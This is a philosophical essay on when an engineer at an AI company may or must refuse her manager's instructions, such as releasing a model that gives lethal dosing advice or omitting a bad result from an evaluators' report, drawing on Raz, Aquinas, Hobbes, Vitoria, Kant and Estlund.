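Going along with a plan sometimes means helping with something one thinks is bad for society. McMahon calls this an ideological concession, and he thinks reasonable people make them when others are willing to do the same. This is a good argument for helping to make the princess set. The engineer may also owe her colleagues some concessions about which product to build first, or how cautious its answers on politics should be.

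Neither the benefit nor this kind of fairness gives her a reason to injure outsiders. The person who receives the lethal dose has no part in the cooperation between colleagues. On benefit, Niko Kolodny, in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, imagines a man called Benny who has reason to improve the lives of two others, Altra and Indy, but may not invade Indy's body to do it, even if he could bring about a greater good. Van Oosterhout (2007), in *Authority and Democracy in Corporate Governance?*, objects that McMahon's view of reasons leaves out the kind of rationality that helps to justify authority in business. If he means self-interest, he is right that it helps explain why people accept managers, since most people earn more in a firm than they would alone, but the engineer's salary can't justify a stranger's death any more than Lego's toys could.

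Risk complicates this, because car makers sell products that will kill some people, yet their employees don't all have a duty to stop the production line. If rights against injury ruled out every act with some chance of injuring someone, hardly any firm could operate. So cooperation can require the engineer to accept a level of risk that she would not have chosen, at least where informed people disagree about it and the users have been warned. A model known to recommend lethal doses is more like a car whose maker knows that the brakes fail. The training run is somewhere between these cases. She might have to accept a testing schedule that she finds too relaxed, but if nobody tests containment before training starts, the level of risk she is supposed to accept is unknown.

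McMahon's later work gives the company another argument. According to the review of *Public Capitalism*, he treats executives as public officials who fill in the details of a social plan that the legislature sets. Employees then have reason to make concessions to executives because their decisions rest on a democratic procedure. The company could say that the legislature allows the release, and that the engineer should accept it as she would accept losing a vote.

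However, a legislature that has never considered a question hasn't decided it. The reviewer imagines the director of the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, using its laboratories to develop nuclear weapons because Congress hasn't specifically addressed the matter. Congress's silence wouldn't authorise that. Similarly, the lack of a law on medical advice from AI models doesn't mean that the public has voted to accept a lethal model.

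### What the manager knows

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave an influential account of when people should let someone else decide for them. Applied to the engineer, his normal justification thesis works like this:

1. She already has reasons that bear on what she should do, such as the safety of the users and the usefulness of the product, whether or not anyone gives her an instruction.
2. She may do better at acting on those reasons if she follows her manager's instructions than if she works out the answer herself.
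3. If so, that is normally enough to show that he has authority over her on that subject.

Raz also thought that an authority's instruction should replace some of the subordinate's own deliberation. *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, another paper by Owens, explains this with an officer who orders a soldier to confiscate a motorist's car. The inconvenience to the motorist is a real reason against taking the car, but the soldier isn't supposed to act on it, because weighing it was the officer's job. Raz calls the soldier's reason for disregarding it an exclusionary reason. The soldier still has to consider some things, such as whether the motorist needs the car to save his life.

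Under the thesis, a manager's authority depends on the subject, so the engineer's manager may have it over the release schedule but not over the safety of medicines. Owens adds that expertise alone doesn't give anyone the power to command. A patient may be foolish to ignore her doctor, and she may even owe it to her family to listen, but the doctor can't oblige her just by telling her what to do. The manager's knowledge can give the engineer good reason to believe that a release is safe, but she no longer has that reason if she learns that it isn't.

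Still, it is often sensible for an engineer to defer to her manager. He may have seen results from four other teams, or know that the public version will have a filter that blocks questions about doses. If she refuses as soon as she sees one alarming answer, she may be acting on a small part of the evidence, and she can easily ask him about it first. If he tells her about the filter and she can check that it works, she should probably go ahead. If he only asks her to trust him, she should consider how reliable he has been before and whether he has looked into the safety question, since he may be an excellent judge of what customers want but know nothing about overdoses.

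In the original example, the engineer is right that there is no filter, so she has no reason to defer about the release. Her manager can't know that the containment works, because nobody has tested it. He might know something else relevant, such as that the new model is too weak to get past even poor barriers, and she should listen to him about that. His expertise supports his instruction least when he tells her to leave out the bad result, because he is keeping evidence from the evaluators, whose expert judgement others will rely on. If he thinks the test was faulty, he can include the result with a note explaining why.

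### How serious and how clear the harm must be

The case for obedience is stronger than it looks in these examples, because the engineer is right in all of them. Real employees are often wrong, and firms can't function if employees may refuse whenever they disagree. This is why Owens thinks a foolish order or an unjustified dismissal can still be binding. He imagines a firm whose workers own it and appoint its managers at an annual meeting. Even these workers have to follow the managers' directions between meetings, because there would probably be chaos if each could ignore any direction she disagreed with.

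Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a release needs 200 people, any one of them can stop it by refusing, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly judging it unacceptable. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that someone stops an acceptable release is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. If they refuse only on evidence so clear that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. So the need for order is a good reason to require very clear evidence before an employee refuses, but it doesn't justify obeying once the employee has that evidence.

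None of the accounts specifies how bad the harm must be before an instruction stops binding. If the duty to obey rests on a promise, the size of the harm matters little. An instruction to cheat a customer out of ten dollars fails to bind for the same reason as an instruction to poison him, while an instruction that is merely unwise still binds. If the duty rests on cooperation, the employee has to tolerate more risk when the benefits are large and informed people disagree about the danger, but she doesn't have to help inflict a serious injury on people who never agreed to bear it.

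On Raz's account, a threat to life can be one of the considerations that an instruction doesn't exclude. He left open whether clear mistakes also cancel an authority's directives, but he distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up a column of whole numbers and gets a fraction, the error is obvious even if the total is off by less than one, while an error of several thousand may be impossible to spot without redoing the sum. An employee who has to redo her manager's analysis to find his mistake loses the benefit of deferring to him, and she may have made the mistake herself. The engineer can see the mistake just by reading the answer, because it recommends a lethal dose.

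How sure she must be also depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that obeying would cause the harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *C* the cost of refusing when the instruction was in fact fine. Obeying has an expected cost of *pH* and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so refusing is better when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should refuse only when harm is more likely than not. If the harm is 99 times worse, a 1 per cent chance is enough. (This is a rough guide, since it treats a violation of someone's rights as just another cost.)

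A rule like this could bring back the chaos that Owens fears, because in a large firm somebody will nearly always see a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The solution is to keep *C* small by refusing as little as possible. If the containment tests would take a week, the engineer can decline to start training until someone has run them. She doesn't need to show that the model would escape, and if she is wrong, the company loses only a week.

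## Refusing for conscience and refusing for the common good

If an instruction doesn't bind the engineer, she is free to refuse it, but she might be just as free to follow it. Her contract gives her no reason to release the faulty model, but she could still release it because she is tired of arguing. Showing that this would be wrong requires a reason against the release that doesn't depend on how she feels.

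People who refuse tend to give two kinds of reason, often in the same conversation. They say "I couldn't live with myself", which is about their own conscience, and "somebody could die", which is about harm to others. For an engineer with strong principles and good evidence, both reasons support refusing. They lead to different conclusions if her manager offers her money, finds a willing colleague, or shows her that she misread the data.

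### Integrity and the right of conscience

In *Rethinking Acts of Conscience*, Garcia (2022) takes conscience to be a set of moral or religious convictions that guide a person's actions and are central to who she is. The usual reason for following it is integrity, which in this debate means acting on one's own principles. A vegetarian cook who won't prepare veal keeps her integrity even if there is nothing wrong with eating veal.

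A right of conscience protects people like the cook, and there is a good argument for protecting them at work in particular. The legal scholar Sabine Tsuruda, in *Good Faith in Employment*, points out that a job commits someone's mind and body to particular ends, such as assembling cars or caring for children, and so partly determines what kind of life she lives. Tsuruda thinks people should therefore have a real say over how they work both before and after they sign a contract. Her earlier article, *Working as Equal Moral Agents* (2020), treats employees, as its title suggests, as people who can still judge right and wrong for themselves while taking orders. In it, she recommended that the law abandon the employee's duty of obedience and refer only to the work an employee has agreed to perform, and she argued that the law should make room for employees who express indignation at work.

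In her later article, Tsuruda looks for this protection in ordinary contract law. American law generally requires the parties to a contract to perform it in good faith, and they can't waive the requirement. Each has to be faithful to their common purpose and to the other's justified expectations. In employment, courts have mainly used this duty to protect employees' financial expectations, but Tsuruda thinks it implies much more. If both parties must follow their shared understanding of the job, neither can decide alone what the job includes. So an employee should be able to ask why a new task is part of her work, and the employer sometimes has to answer. If he won't, she may decline the task without breaking her contract, even if the task turns out to have been part of her job.

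An employee may also refuse an instruction if her contract is genuinely ambiguous about whether she must follow it. Outside employment, when a contract leaves it unclear whether someone has promised to do something, the usual conclusion is that she hasn't. Tsuruda sees no reason to let employers pick the meaning they prefer. The right to refuse has limits. Stopping work without warning can injure colleagues or patients, so an employee may have to give notice or wait for a safer time.

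Suppose the engineer's company has always tested containment before training a model. When her manager tells her to skip the tests, she could ask how this fits the job she accepted. If he says only that it is none of her business, she could decline to start the run. Most American employees currently have no similar protection.

But the argument depends on the scope of her job, not on what the work does to outsiders. If her contract had said clearly that staff would sometimes train models before testing containment, the instruction would be within her job and the argument wouldn't help her. An employer and an employee can share a purpose that is terrible for everyone else. Tsuruda set out to protect employees from their employers, and the people who would take the lethal dose aren't parties to the contract.

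### Why the right does not produce a duty

Even a very strong right of conscience would leave the engineer free to comply, because she can decide whether to use it. Similarly, a right to strike doesn't make it wrong to go to work. If the engineer can waive her right, she can also agree to waive it in exchange for money.

Some rights can't be waived, and John Paul II thought the right to refuse injustice was one of them, but that doesn't make refusing a duty. In most democracies a citizen can't sell her vote, but she can stay home on election day. Likewise, the engineer might have a right of conscience that no contract could remove, and releasing the model still wouldn't violate it.

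A defender of conscience could answer that integrity is itself a duty. Garcia thinks people owe it to themselves to follow their consciences, although other duties can outweigh this one. In 1959, the philosopher Marcus Singer pressed an old puzzle about duties to oneself. Someone who is owed a duty can usually release the person who owes it, as a lender can forgive a debt. If the engineer owes the duty to herself, she can release herself whenever she likes, and then she hardly has a duty at all. Her defender might reply that nobody can release herself from a duty that protects her own moral agency.

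Even if that reply works, the duty has the wrong content. It requires her to follow whatever convictions she has, so an engineer who sincerely believed that progress justified a few deaths would keep her integrity by releasing the model. It also gives an odd reason for refusing in the ordinary case. If the engineer told a user that she had held the model back to stay true to herself, he might feel that she had missed the main reason not to release it, which is that he could die.

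### What a command is for

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that law exists for the common good and binds people in conscience if it is just (*Question 96. The power of human law*, in New Advent's English text of the *Summa Theologiae*). A just law aims at the common good, stays within the lawmaker's powers, and shares out burdens proportionately. A law that taxes subjects to feed the ruler's greed or vanity fails the first condition. Aquinas thought such laws were closer to acts of violence than to laws, and that they did not bind in conscience.

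He then allowed an exception, that people may have to comply with an unjust law "in order to avoid scandal or disturbance", where scandal means setting an example that leads others to do wrong. An employer could use this exception to argue for compliance, because refusals disrupt work, such as when a company is trying to release a product.

The exception is narrow. Aquinas supports it with a passage from the Gospel of Matthew in which a man whose coat is taken gives up his own cloak as well. Nothing in the passage suggests that he may hand over his neighbour's cloak to keep the peace. Aquinas might well advise the engineer to put up with an unfair pay cut, but that advice would not extend to harm to the users, which isn't hers to accept.

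Aquinas had a separate rule for laws that oppose what he called the divine good. Nobody may obey these, whatever disturbance follows. His example is a tyrant who orders idolatry, but the rule covers anything else contrary to divine law, which for him included the commandments against killing and bearing false witness. So a subject has a liberty to refuse a command that merely wrongs him and a duty to refuse one that would have him do wrong, and which applies depends largely on who would be hurt.

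A reader who doesn't believe in divine law can keep most of this argument by replacing divine law with any duty that people have to one another before an employer gives an order, such as the duty not to kill, or not to deceive people who are relying on them. An instruction to break one of these duties binds the engineer no more than a promise to break it would. She still has a duty not to do the act, just as she would if nobody had told her to do it.

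Aquinas also applied these limits outside the state. New Advent's *Question 104. Obedience* considers children, servants and members of religious orders alongside political subjects. It says a subordinate may not have to obey if a higher authority has commanded otherwise or if the matter is outside the superior's authority. A monk vows obedience only in matters concerning his order's way of life, though he may choose to do more than he owes by obeying in other lawful matters. But the same article, in CCEL's *Whether subjects are bound to obey*, describes obedience in unlawful matters as "indiscreet". Similarly, the engineer might be generous to work through a weekend that her contract doesn't cover, but it wouldn't be generous to mislead the evaluators.

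CatholicBridge's *The Moral Authority of Law* extends the account to groups that people join by making a common commitment. A company resembles such a group more than it resembles a kingdom. Fairness requires members to carry out even decisions they find burdensome, much as McMahon's employees make concessions to one another. There are three exceptions. A member must not obey if she is convinced that she would be doing wrong, and she can't obey if she has another duty and can't carry out both. The third exception applies when she can see that the goods the group exists to pursue urgently require an exception to its rules.

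That last exception would apply to some AI companies that say they exist to develop the technology safely or for everyone's benefit. An engineer at one of them could tell her manager that releasing a lethal model defeats the purpose they both signed up for. At a company with no declared purpose except profit, she would have to argue that the release itself is wrong.

### Turning the duty to obey around

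Candice Delmas reaches a similar conclusion without theology in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She starts from the reasons philosophers usually give for obeying the law. Some of these reasons appeal to justice, since everyone has a duty to support just institutions. Others appeal to fairness, since a person who benefits from other people's restraint should accept the same restraint. Still others appeal to aid, because law protects people from serious danger and everyone should help people in danger when the burden is reasonable.

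Delmas asks what these duties require when the law itself is part of the injustice, and argues that they can then require people to resist it. A duty to support just institutions is also a reason to oppose unjust ones. Going along with a scheme that exploits people is a way of treating them unfairly. And helping someone in danger sometimes means breaking a law, as it did for people who sheltered fugitive slaves in the nineteenth-century United States. (Delmas also argues from membership in a political community, which has no obvious equivalent in a firm.)

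These duties can count against an employer's instruction in much the same way. The engineer owes her colleagues some concessions because they make concessions to her. But if that is a matter of fairness, it is hard to see why fairness should apply only to her team and not to the people who would take the dose. Her duty to aid is also easier to satisfy here than in most rescues, because she only has to avoid helping to poison the users, not find them or protect them from anyone else. People generally accept that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help.

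Justice matters most in the case of the report. For the release, the individual users' claim not to be harmed is enough to explain why the engineer should refuse, without appeal to the common good. Leaving one test result out of the report might harm nobody, because the test could have been faulty or another team might fix the model before anyone uses it. But outside evaluation works only if companies report what they find, and many people who will never read a report depend on that evaluation. Employees who leave out bad results on instruction therefore damage a common good, even when nobody gets hurt.

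Delmas wrote about citizens and mostly about serious injustice, so her book doesn't show that every questionable product calls for resistance. Duties to resist also tend to leave people some choice about when and how to act, such as whether to join a march or give money. The engineer's duty not to take part in a particular release leaves her much less choice, because it forbids one specific act.

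### Who decides what the common good requires

People disagree deeply about the common good. One engineer may believe that any more powerful model endangers humanity, while another believes that faster progress will save lives, and both could cite the common good. If every employee refused whatever she judged to be bad for society, the result would resemble the disorder Hobbes feared from private conscience.

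The disagreement is mostly about what a good society should build, and much less about the conditions people need whatever they want to build. Lethal medical advice and safety evidence that nobody can trust are bad on almost any account of a good life. So the case for a duty to refuse is strong when the instruction would damage one of those basic conditions. It is weak when informed people disagree about whether the result would be damage at all, as they do about many military contracts. An employee who objects to such a contract may have a right of conscience to decline it, but it would be much harder for her to show that all her colleagues must decline it too.

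A second worry is that employers and governments also appeal to the common good. The engineer's manager could say that the model gives sound advice to a million people who can't afford a doctor, and lethal advice to ten. He could even quote Aquinas, who wrote that each person belongs to the community as a part belongs to a whole, and that nature lets a part suffer to save the whole (New Advent's text).

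The manager is probably wrong to compare releasing this model with releasing no model. If the company can block questions about doses and release the model a month later, most of the million people get most of the benefit and nobody gets the lethal advice. He has also left out the rest of Aquinas's sentence, which concerns laws that impose *proportionate* burdens. The ten people who die would bear the whole burden, without warning, for a company that has no public authority to impose it.

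But suppose no filter is possible and the million really will go without. Then the common good alone may not give the engineer a clear answer, especially on a reading that treats people as parts of a whole. The ten are protected by their own right not to be killed by a product its maker knows to be deadly. So an argument from the common good needs individual rights, here the users' rather than the engineer's, to limit what anyone may do in its name.

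Finally, she may be wrong. Aquinas gave the example of a besieged city with a law that its gates must stay shut. If the enemy is chasing some of the city's defenders back to the walls, the guards should open the gates, because the law was meant to protect the city. But he limited this exception to sudden risks that need an immediate remedy. Otherwise, he said, ordinary people aren't competent to decide what is useful to the city and should leave the decision to those in authority.

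This is sensible advice about the training run. There is no emergency, so the engineer has time to ask someone with the authority to decide whether the schedule is worth the risk, and she should wait for an answer before starting. The advice is less useful for the report. Aquinas was discussing exceptions to good laws, where the official and the guard both want to save the city. A more senior manager's permission wouldn't make it right for her to deceive the evaluators. And in a company, the person with authority to review an instruction may be the person who gave it.

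### Where the two grounds part company

Suppose the manager offers the engineer $20,000 to release the model by Friday. If she is refusing only on grounds of conscience, she can take the money. She might think less of herself, but she was free not to use that right. If she is refusing to protect the users, the offer makes no difference, because she would be selling something that belongs to them. The same is true of a payment for leaving out the bad result. The training run is less clear. If reasonable people could accept the risk, refusing is optional, and her conscience may be her only reason to turn down the money.

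The quality of an employee's reasons also matters more if she appeals to the common good than if she appeals to conscience. Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War* compares a doctor who won't perform abortions with a soldier who won't fight. The doctor, like Brownlee's Jehovah's Witness, doesn't have to show that her convictions are sound. The soldier has to explain why he believes his orders are unjust, and the law should protect him only if he has good reason to believe it. He can't protect his refusal by appealing to the word of God. According to Lacuna, he doesn't need special information to have good reason. An order to use biological weapons is enough, and so is a war that isn't clearly one of self-defence.

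If the engineer tells her manager that medical chatbots offend her religion, she is in the doctor's position. She may have a right to step aside, but she has given nobody else a reason to stop. If she instead shows him a conversation in which the model recommends a lethal dose, she is in the soldier's position, and anybody can check what she says. Having to give reasons also helps protect her against her own mistakes.

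She doesn't have to convince him, however, because her reason is just as good if he reads the conversation and dismisses it. A junior colleague who found the same conversation but couldn't explain the pharmacology would also have a reason to refuse, though he might find it harder to get anyone to listen.

The doctor's side of Lacuna's contrast is more controversial than it sounds. Some writers on medical ethics think that objectors should have to show that their convictions are reasonable. Garcia requires only that an objection contain no obvious factual errors or illogical reasoning. A doctor who refused to vaccinate children because she thought the vaccine contained tracking devices would fail even that test. So a right of conscience can come with a low minimum standard, which a doctor can meet without being right about the moral status of a foetus.

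The manager can satisfy the engineer's right of conscience by moving her to other work, as Ortho offered to do with Dr Pierce, but the model is just as dangerous when a colleague works on it.

Having a willing colleague can affect the two kinds of refusal in opposite ways. Garcia notes that a doctor's or a baker's refusal matters less if customers can easily go to another one, and more if it threatens the supply of the service. A replacement meets the patients' or customers' legitimate need for the service, which solves the problem the refusal created. But if someone replaces the engineer, the problem her refusal was meant to avoid returns.

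Her manager may still ask her to explain the release process to the colleague or hand over her notes. Garcia mentions tests from Catholic moral theology for whether helping makes a person complicit, including how close the help is to the wrong, whether the wrongdoer could do without it, and how serious the wrong is. Walking a colleague through the release of a lethal model is close to the wrong and may be indispensable to it, while continuing to maintain the company's payroll software is neither. She should probably decline to help with the handover, and she should tell her manager that moving her hasn't resolved her objection. Whether she has to do more depends partly on whether she could still prevent the harm.

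The colleague who takes over may have no scruples, in which case a right of conscience has nothing in him to protect. If conscience were the only basis for a duty to refuse, he would do nothing wrong by releasing a model that it would be wrong for the engineer to release. That is very hard to believe, because the model, the evidence and the likely deaths are the same. Even if he cares only about his bonus and no argument would move him, he can still have a reason to refuse, just as a poisoner who feels no reluctance still has a duty not to kill.

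This seems to me the best reason to rest the duty on other people's good.

The distinction also affects how a company behaves over time. If only people with scruples have to refuse, careful employees will gradually move away from dangerous projects, and the work will end up with those who worry least. A duty that applies to everyone at least gives the engineer grounds to tell her successor that he ought to refuse as well.

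A harder case is a colleague with strong scruples on the other side, who sincerely believes that people will die with every month of delay. Aquinas held that even a mistaken conscience binds, so this colleague would do wrong to act against it. If he has his facts wrong, he would also do wrong to follow it. Aquinas answered that a mistake excuses a person only if it isn't his own fault, and that a person can escape the dilemma by correcting his conscience. The colleague should therefore read the conversation about the dose before he acts, because sincerity doesn't excuse him if he has refused to read it.

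### How to refuse

Philosophers mostly ask when refusal is justified or when the authorities should accommodate it, but Garcia asks how people should behave while refusing. He thinks they have a duty to follow their consciences and a duty not to undermine the social order, and that either duty can outweigh the other.

People's consciences are sometimes wrong. If someone should sometimes defer to authority, then she should sometimes act against what she thinks is right, which sounds like a contradiction. The philosopher Gerald Gaus tried to remove it by distinguishing two senses of conscience. In the narrow sense, a person's conscience is her private moral convictions. In the inclusive sense, it is her judgement after she has considered everything that matters, including the claims of authority, so she never has to choose between conscience and authority.

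Garcia adopts the inclusive sense but thinks Gaus promises too much. A person's final judgement may still require her to sacrifice one thing she values deeply for another, and it can be mistaken because of bias or bad reasoning. On this view, integrity requires her to be faithful to her considered judgement, even if she still feels conflicted.

The engineer's feeling that her company releases everything too fast is a private conviction. Before she refuses to release the model, she should consider her manager's role, what her colleagues need from her, and the people who would benefit from it. If she still concludes that she can't release it, her refusal deserves much more respect than her first reaction did.

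Garcia then sets out seven principles for conscientious objectors. An objection should be sincere, concern the objector's core principles, and meet the minimum standard of rationality. It should not be a bare demand for freedom, since everyone in a society accepts some limits. Objectors should also avoid turning impersonal matters into personal ones, look for a reasonable compromise, and care about the common good.

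The warning about impersonal matters is useful at work. Garcia worries about scrupulosity, an excessive concern with one's own moral purity, which often goes with objecting to one wrong while ignoring others that are just as bad. An engineer who treats every disagreement about the release schedule as a matter of conscience will exhaust her colleagues, and they may not listen when she finds something that could kill people.

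Garcia's main example of compromise is a baker who disapproves of same-sex marriage and receives an order for a wedding cake from a same-sex couple. The baker could make the cake and put up a notice saying that his cakes endorse nothing. If he objects only to writing the message, he could sell the cake and tell the couple to get the lettering done elsewhere. Garcia prefers either arrangement to a flat refusal, because he thinks the baker should value treating the couple with respect as well as following his conscience.

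Some compromises would work for the engineer too. She could agree to release the model for writing and programming if it declines all questions about medicines and the restriction holds up when she tests it. But she shouldn't agree to release it just because lethal answers have become half as common. The baker is compromising between two of his own values, so he may give up part of one to keep part of the other. The remaining lethal answers would endanger people who have no part in the engineer's negotiation.

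Garcia is mostly thinking of objectors who burden other people, such as a baker whose refusal burdens the couple who want the cake, so his list includes the common good as something that should restrain the objector. In the engineer's case, the common good is the main reason to refuse, and most of the burden falls on the company's schedule. She still owes her manager an honest explanation and as much notice as she can give, but not the kind of accommodation that a baker owes his customers.

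If no compromise is available, Garcia recommends trying to reform the institution or giving up one's commitment to it. He quotes John F. Kennedy, who promised during his presidential campaign to resign if the office required him to violate his conscience or the national interest. Resigning would settle the engineer's problem of conscience, because she would have no further part in the work. It would do less for the people who depend on the evaluators, particularly if she left without saying why. Before she resigns, she should at least put her objection in writing to someone in the company with the authority to correct the report.

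## What subjects and soldiers may refuse

If the engineer objects in writing and the company repeats the instruction, she is in a position like that of a subject whose ruler commands something wrong and will punish anyone who disobeys. Political writers discussed this problem long before technology companies existed. Several of them thought that a subject had to refuse some commands but could never use force against the ruler, even to escape punishment. They saw nothing unusual in a duty to refuse without a right of refusal.

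### The soldier who knows

The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria lectured in 1539 on the law of war and Spain's conquests in the Americas. In *The Second Relectio*, he argued that a subject who is convinced that a war is unjust must not fight in it, even if his prince orders him to. He reasoned that nobody can authorise the killing of an innocent person, and the enemy in an unjust war are innocent, so the prince can't authorise a soldier to kill them. A prince can't lawfully order anyone to kill innocent citizens, and Vitoria saw no reason to treat foreigners differently.

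Vitoria didn't expect every soldier to investigate whether a war was just. Members of the prince's council must examine its cause, because they could prevent the war, and anyone who can save his neighbours from death ought to do so. If they neglect this, they share the responsibility. Ordinary subjects may rely on their betters. A prince can't explain every act of state to everyone, and a public decision is normally enough evidence for them that the war is just. Vitoria also thought it would be futile for a common soldier to inquire, because nobody would listen to him.

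That last reason excuses the soldier from investigating whether the war is just. But once he knows it is unjust, he must refuse to fight, even though his refusal can't stop it. He also may not avoid learning this. Some wars are so plainly unjust that ignorance is no excuse, and Vitoria compares the men who fight in them to the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's orders.

Vitoria held that a soldier who is unsure whether a war is just may serve in it. Adrian of Utrecht, who later became pope, had said that such a soldier sins because he risks doing wrong. Vitoria replied that doubting whether a war is just isn't the same as doubting whether one may serve in it. A lictor, the officer who carried out a Roman magistrate's sentences, could doubt a sentence and still know that he had to carry it out. Vitoria also argued that people should take the safer course when in doubt, and he thought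 betraying one's country to its enemies was much worse than fighting despite a doubt.

At an AI company, the people who approve releases have the councillors' duty to investigate, and the engineer could normally rely on them. But she has read the conversation that recommends a lethal dose, so she is like the soldier who knows. She is in doubt only about the training run. The rule about taking the safer course supports waiting in that case, because a week of containment tests doesn't expose anyone to an enemy.

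### Liberty under an absolute ruler

Thomas Hobbes wanted a sovereign with almost unlimited power, but in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* (1651) he lists commands that a subject may refuse. A man doesn't have to kill or wound himself, go without food or medicine, or confess to a crime without a promise of pardon. Hobbes's reason is that nobody can make a valid agreement not to defend his own body.

Hobbes then extends the argument to killing other people. He holds that by submitting to a sovereign, each subject authorises everything the sovereign does but doesn't promise to do those things himself. The subject has in effect said "Kill me, or my fellow, if you please", but he hasn't agreed to do the killing. Any obligation to carry out a dangerous or dishonourable task must come from the purpose for which people set up a sovereign, which is peace among themselves and defence against a common enemy.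 The subject is at liberty to refuse unless refusing would frustrate that purpose.

Hobbes says a man may decline to fight if he sends an adequate substitute, because the commonwealth loses nothing. He also allows for natural timidity, so someone who runs from battle out of fear acts dishonourably but not unjustly. A man who has enlisted or taken recruiting money can't use that excuse. When the country's defence needs everyone who can bear arms, they must all fight.

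In *Leviathan*, the common good is therefore a reason against refusing, whereas for Aquinas it was a reason to deny that some commands bind. Hobbes doesn't discuss in the chapter whether the enemy are innocent, and he gives the subject no duty to refuse. By his reasoning, the engineer would be free to decline the release, since peace doesn't depend on it, but nothing in the chapter would forbid her to go ahead. Hobbes accepts a refusal when a substitute is provided, but if a willing colleague takes the engineer's place, her refusal does nothing for the users.

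The soldier's liberty to refuse also comes without any claim. Hobbes says that the soldier may in many cases refuse without injustice, even though the sovereign has "Right enough to punish his refusall with death".

Readers have disagreed ever since about whether these liberties limit the sovereign. John Bramhall, a bishop and contemporary critic, suggested renaming the book the "Rebel's Catechism". Sheridan (2011), in *Resisting the Scaffold*, argues against modern scholars who also think that Hobbes leaves subjects to decide for themselves when their obligation ends. A condemned man who struggles with his executioner isn't disputing the law, which he helped to authorise, and his right to struggle doesn't oblige the executioner to stop. Sheridan adds that Hobbes considered it a disease of the commonwealth for private people to think themselves judges of good and evil.

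Sreedhar (2013), in *Hobbes on Resistance*, finds a broader right to disobey and resist, which covers some cases where the subject's life isn't directly threatened. Wagner (2019), in *Laws Living and Armed*, agrees that subjects have some power to act against the sovereign, but argues that they have it only to protect sovereignty. On Wagner's reading, they must even defend absolute authority against a ruler who tries to legislate it away. A passage in chapter 21 fits this reading well, since Hobbes there treats a grant of liberty as void if it would leave the sovereign unable to protect his subjects.

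The text partly supports both sides. The liberty in the passage on dishonourable tasks need not concern the subject's own survival, as Sreedhar's reading requires. But Sheridan is right that it doesn't restrict the sovereign, who may still execute a subject who uses it. The liberty is also insecure, because the sovereign decides what peace and defence require. If he announces that a particular refusal would frustrate them, the subject has nobody to appeal to.

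### Refusing without resisting

The philosopher George Berkeley defended a stricter rule against rebellion in *Passive Obedience* (1712), based on his sermons at Trinity College Dublin. Despite its title, the doctrine allows refusal. If the supreme power commands something that conscience forbids, the subject refuses and accepts the penalty without fighting back.

Berkeley started from the premise that God wants the well-being of all people. He argued that if individuals judged each case by its consequences, they would often be mistaken and would rarely agree, so God must want them to follow general rules that promote well-being when everyone keeps them. One of these rules forbids rebellion, because rebellion risks anarchy, and Berkeley allowed no exception for subjects of a tyrant.

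He also thought that prohibitions bind more strictly than positive duties. A person can keep every prohibition at once by not acting, but a positive duty, such as carrying out orders, can conflict with a prohibition, and then the prohibition takes priority. A subject whose king orders a murder must not commit it and must not rebel, so he can only refuse and accept the punishment. The engineer could likewise refuse to release the model, leave the company's servers alone and accept her dismissal. But Berkeley's argument for submission depends on the danger of anarchy, so it does not count against challenging the dismissal in court.

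Immanuel Kant's essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) seems to leave less room for refusal. Kant distinguishes between using one's reason in one's post, which he confusingly calls its private use, and using it publicly as a scholar writing for readers. An officer on duty must obey an order without arguing about whether it is sensible, but nobody may fairly stop him from publishing his criticisms of the army. Similarly, a clergyman must teach his congregation the creed of the church that employs him, but may publish his doubts about it.

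The clergyman can teach doctrines he doubts, because there may be some truth in them and they don't contradict the core of religion. If he thought they contradicted it, he couldn't keep his post in good conscience and would have to resign. The essay sets no such limit on the officer's obedience, but it discusses orders that seem unwise to him, not wicked ones. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant says that people must not obey a human command to do something evil in itself.

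An engineer who has to release a product she finds mediocre is in the position of Kant's officer. If her manager tells her to mislead the evaluators, she is at least in the position of the clergyman who can't continue in his post. Kant also asked the officer to obey only while he was free to publish his objections. A company that forbids its staff to speak publicly about their work can't use Kant's argument to demand their obedience.

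### The jailer's case for obeying

Modern philosophers have mostly discussed soldiers. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (Venezia and Sánchez Brígido, 2023) describes the two main positions. On the traditional view, soldiers who follow the rules of combat do no wrong by fighting, even if their country's war is unjust. Revisionists such as McMahan reply that soldiers on the unjust side aren't permitted to kill their enemies at all.

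Estlund (2007), in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, takes a position between them. He starts with Jason, a jailer who has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and the jurors did their best. Jason could let the prisoner escape a 20-year sentence without anyone knowing he had done it on purpose. Estlund thinks Jason has a duty to keep the man in jail. For readers who doubt this, he offers a second version in which the prisoner really did embezzle $1,000, but any sentence over five years would be indefensible. He expects that most people don't think the jailer should secretly release him after five years.

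He then extends this reasoning to an executioner, assuming for the sake of argument that capital punishment can be just, and to soldiers. In each case the duty to obey depends on two conditions.

- **Honest mistake.** The order must come from a procedure that makes a competent effort to get the answer right and tends to succeed. Suppose citizens decided whom to jail by voting for the people they disliked. The vote could be perfectly fair, but the jailer couldn't say that somebody else had looked after the question of guilt.
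- **Range of error.** The order must be reasonably close to what would be just if the facts were as the authority believes, and its belief about the facts must not be too unreasonable. No trial, however careful, could oblige a jailer to boil someone in oil.

Estlund applies this to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. He assumes that the war could be just only if Iraq was a serious threat, and that American political procedures were good enough. A soldier with good reason to think Iraq wasn't a threat would still have to fight, as long as the government's mistake was not too unreasonable. If the soldier believed the government's claims were utterly irrational or dishonest, he might be permitted or even required to refuse.

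He doesn't accept immediate resignation as an easy solution. If Jason may resign on the spot to avoid this order, so may each replacement, and then nobody has a duty to carry out the sentence.

Estlund criticises Vitoria for needing a public debate reliable enough to remove the soldier's doubts. But Vitoria let soldiers with doubts serve, so he needed much less. Their disagreement is about the soldier who is convinced that the war is unjust. Vitoria forbids him to fight, whereas Estlund requires him to fight if the procedure was sound and the mistake was reasonable.

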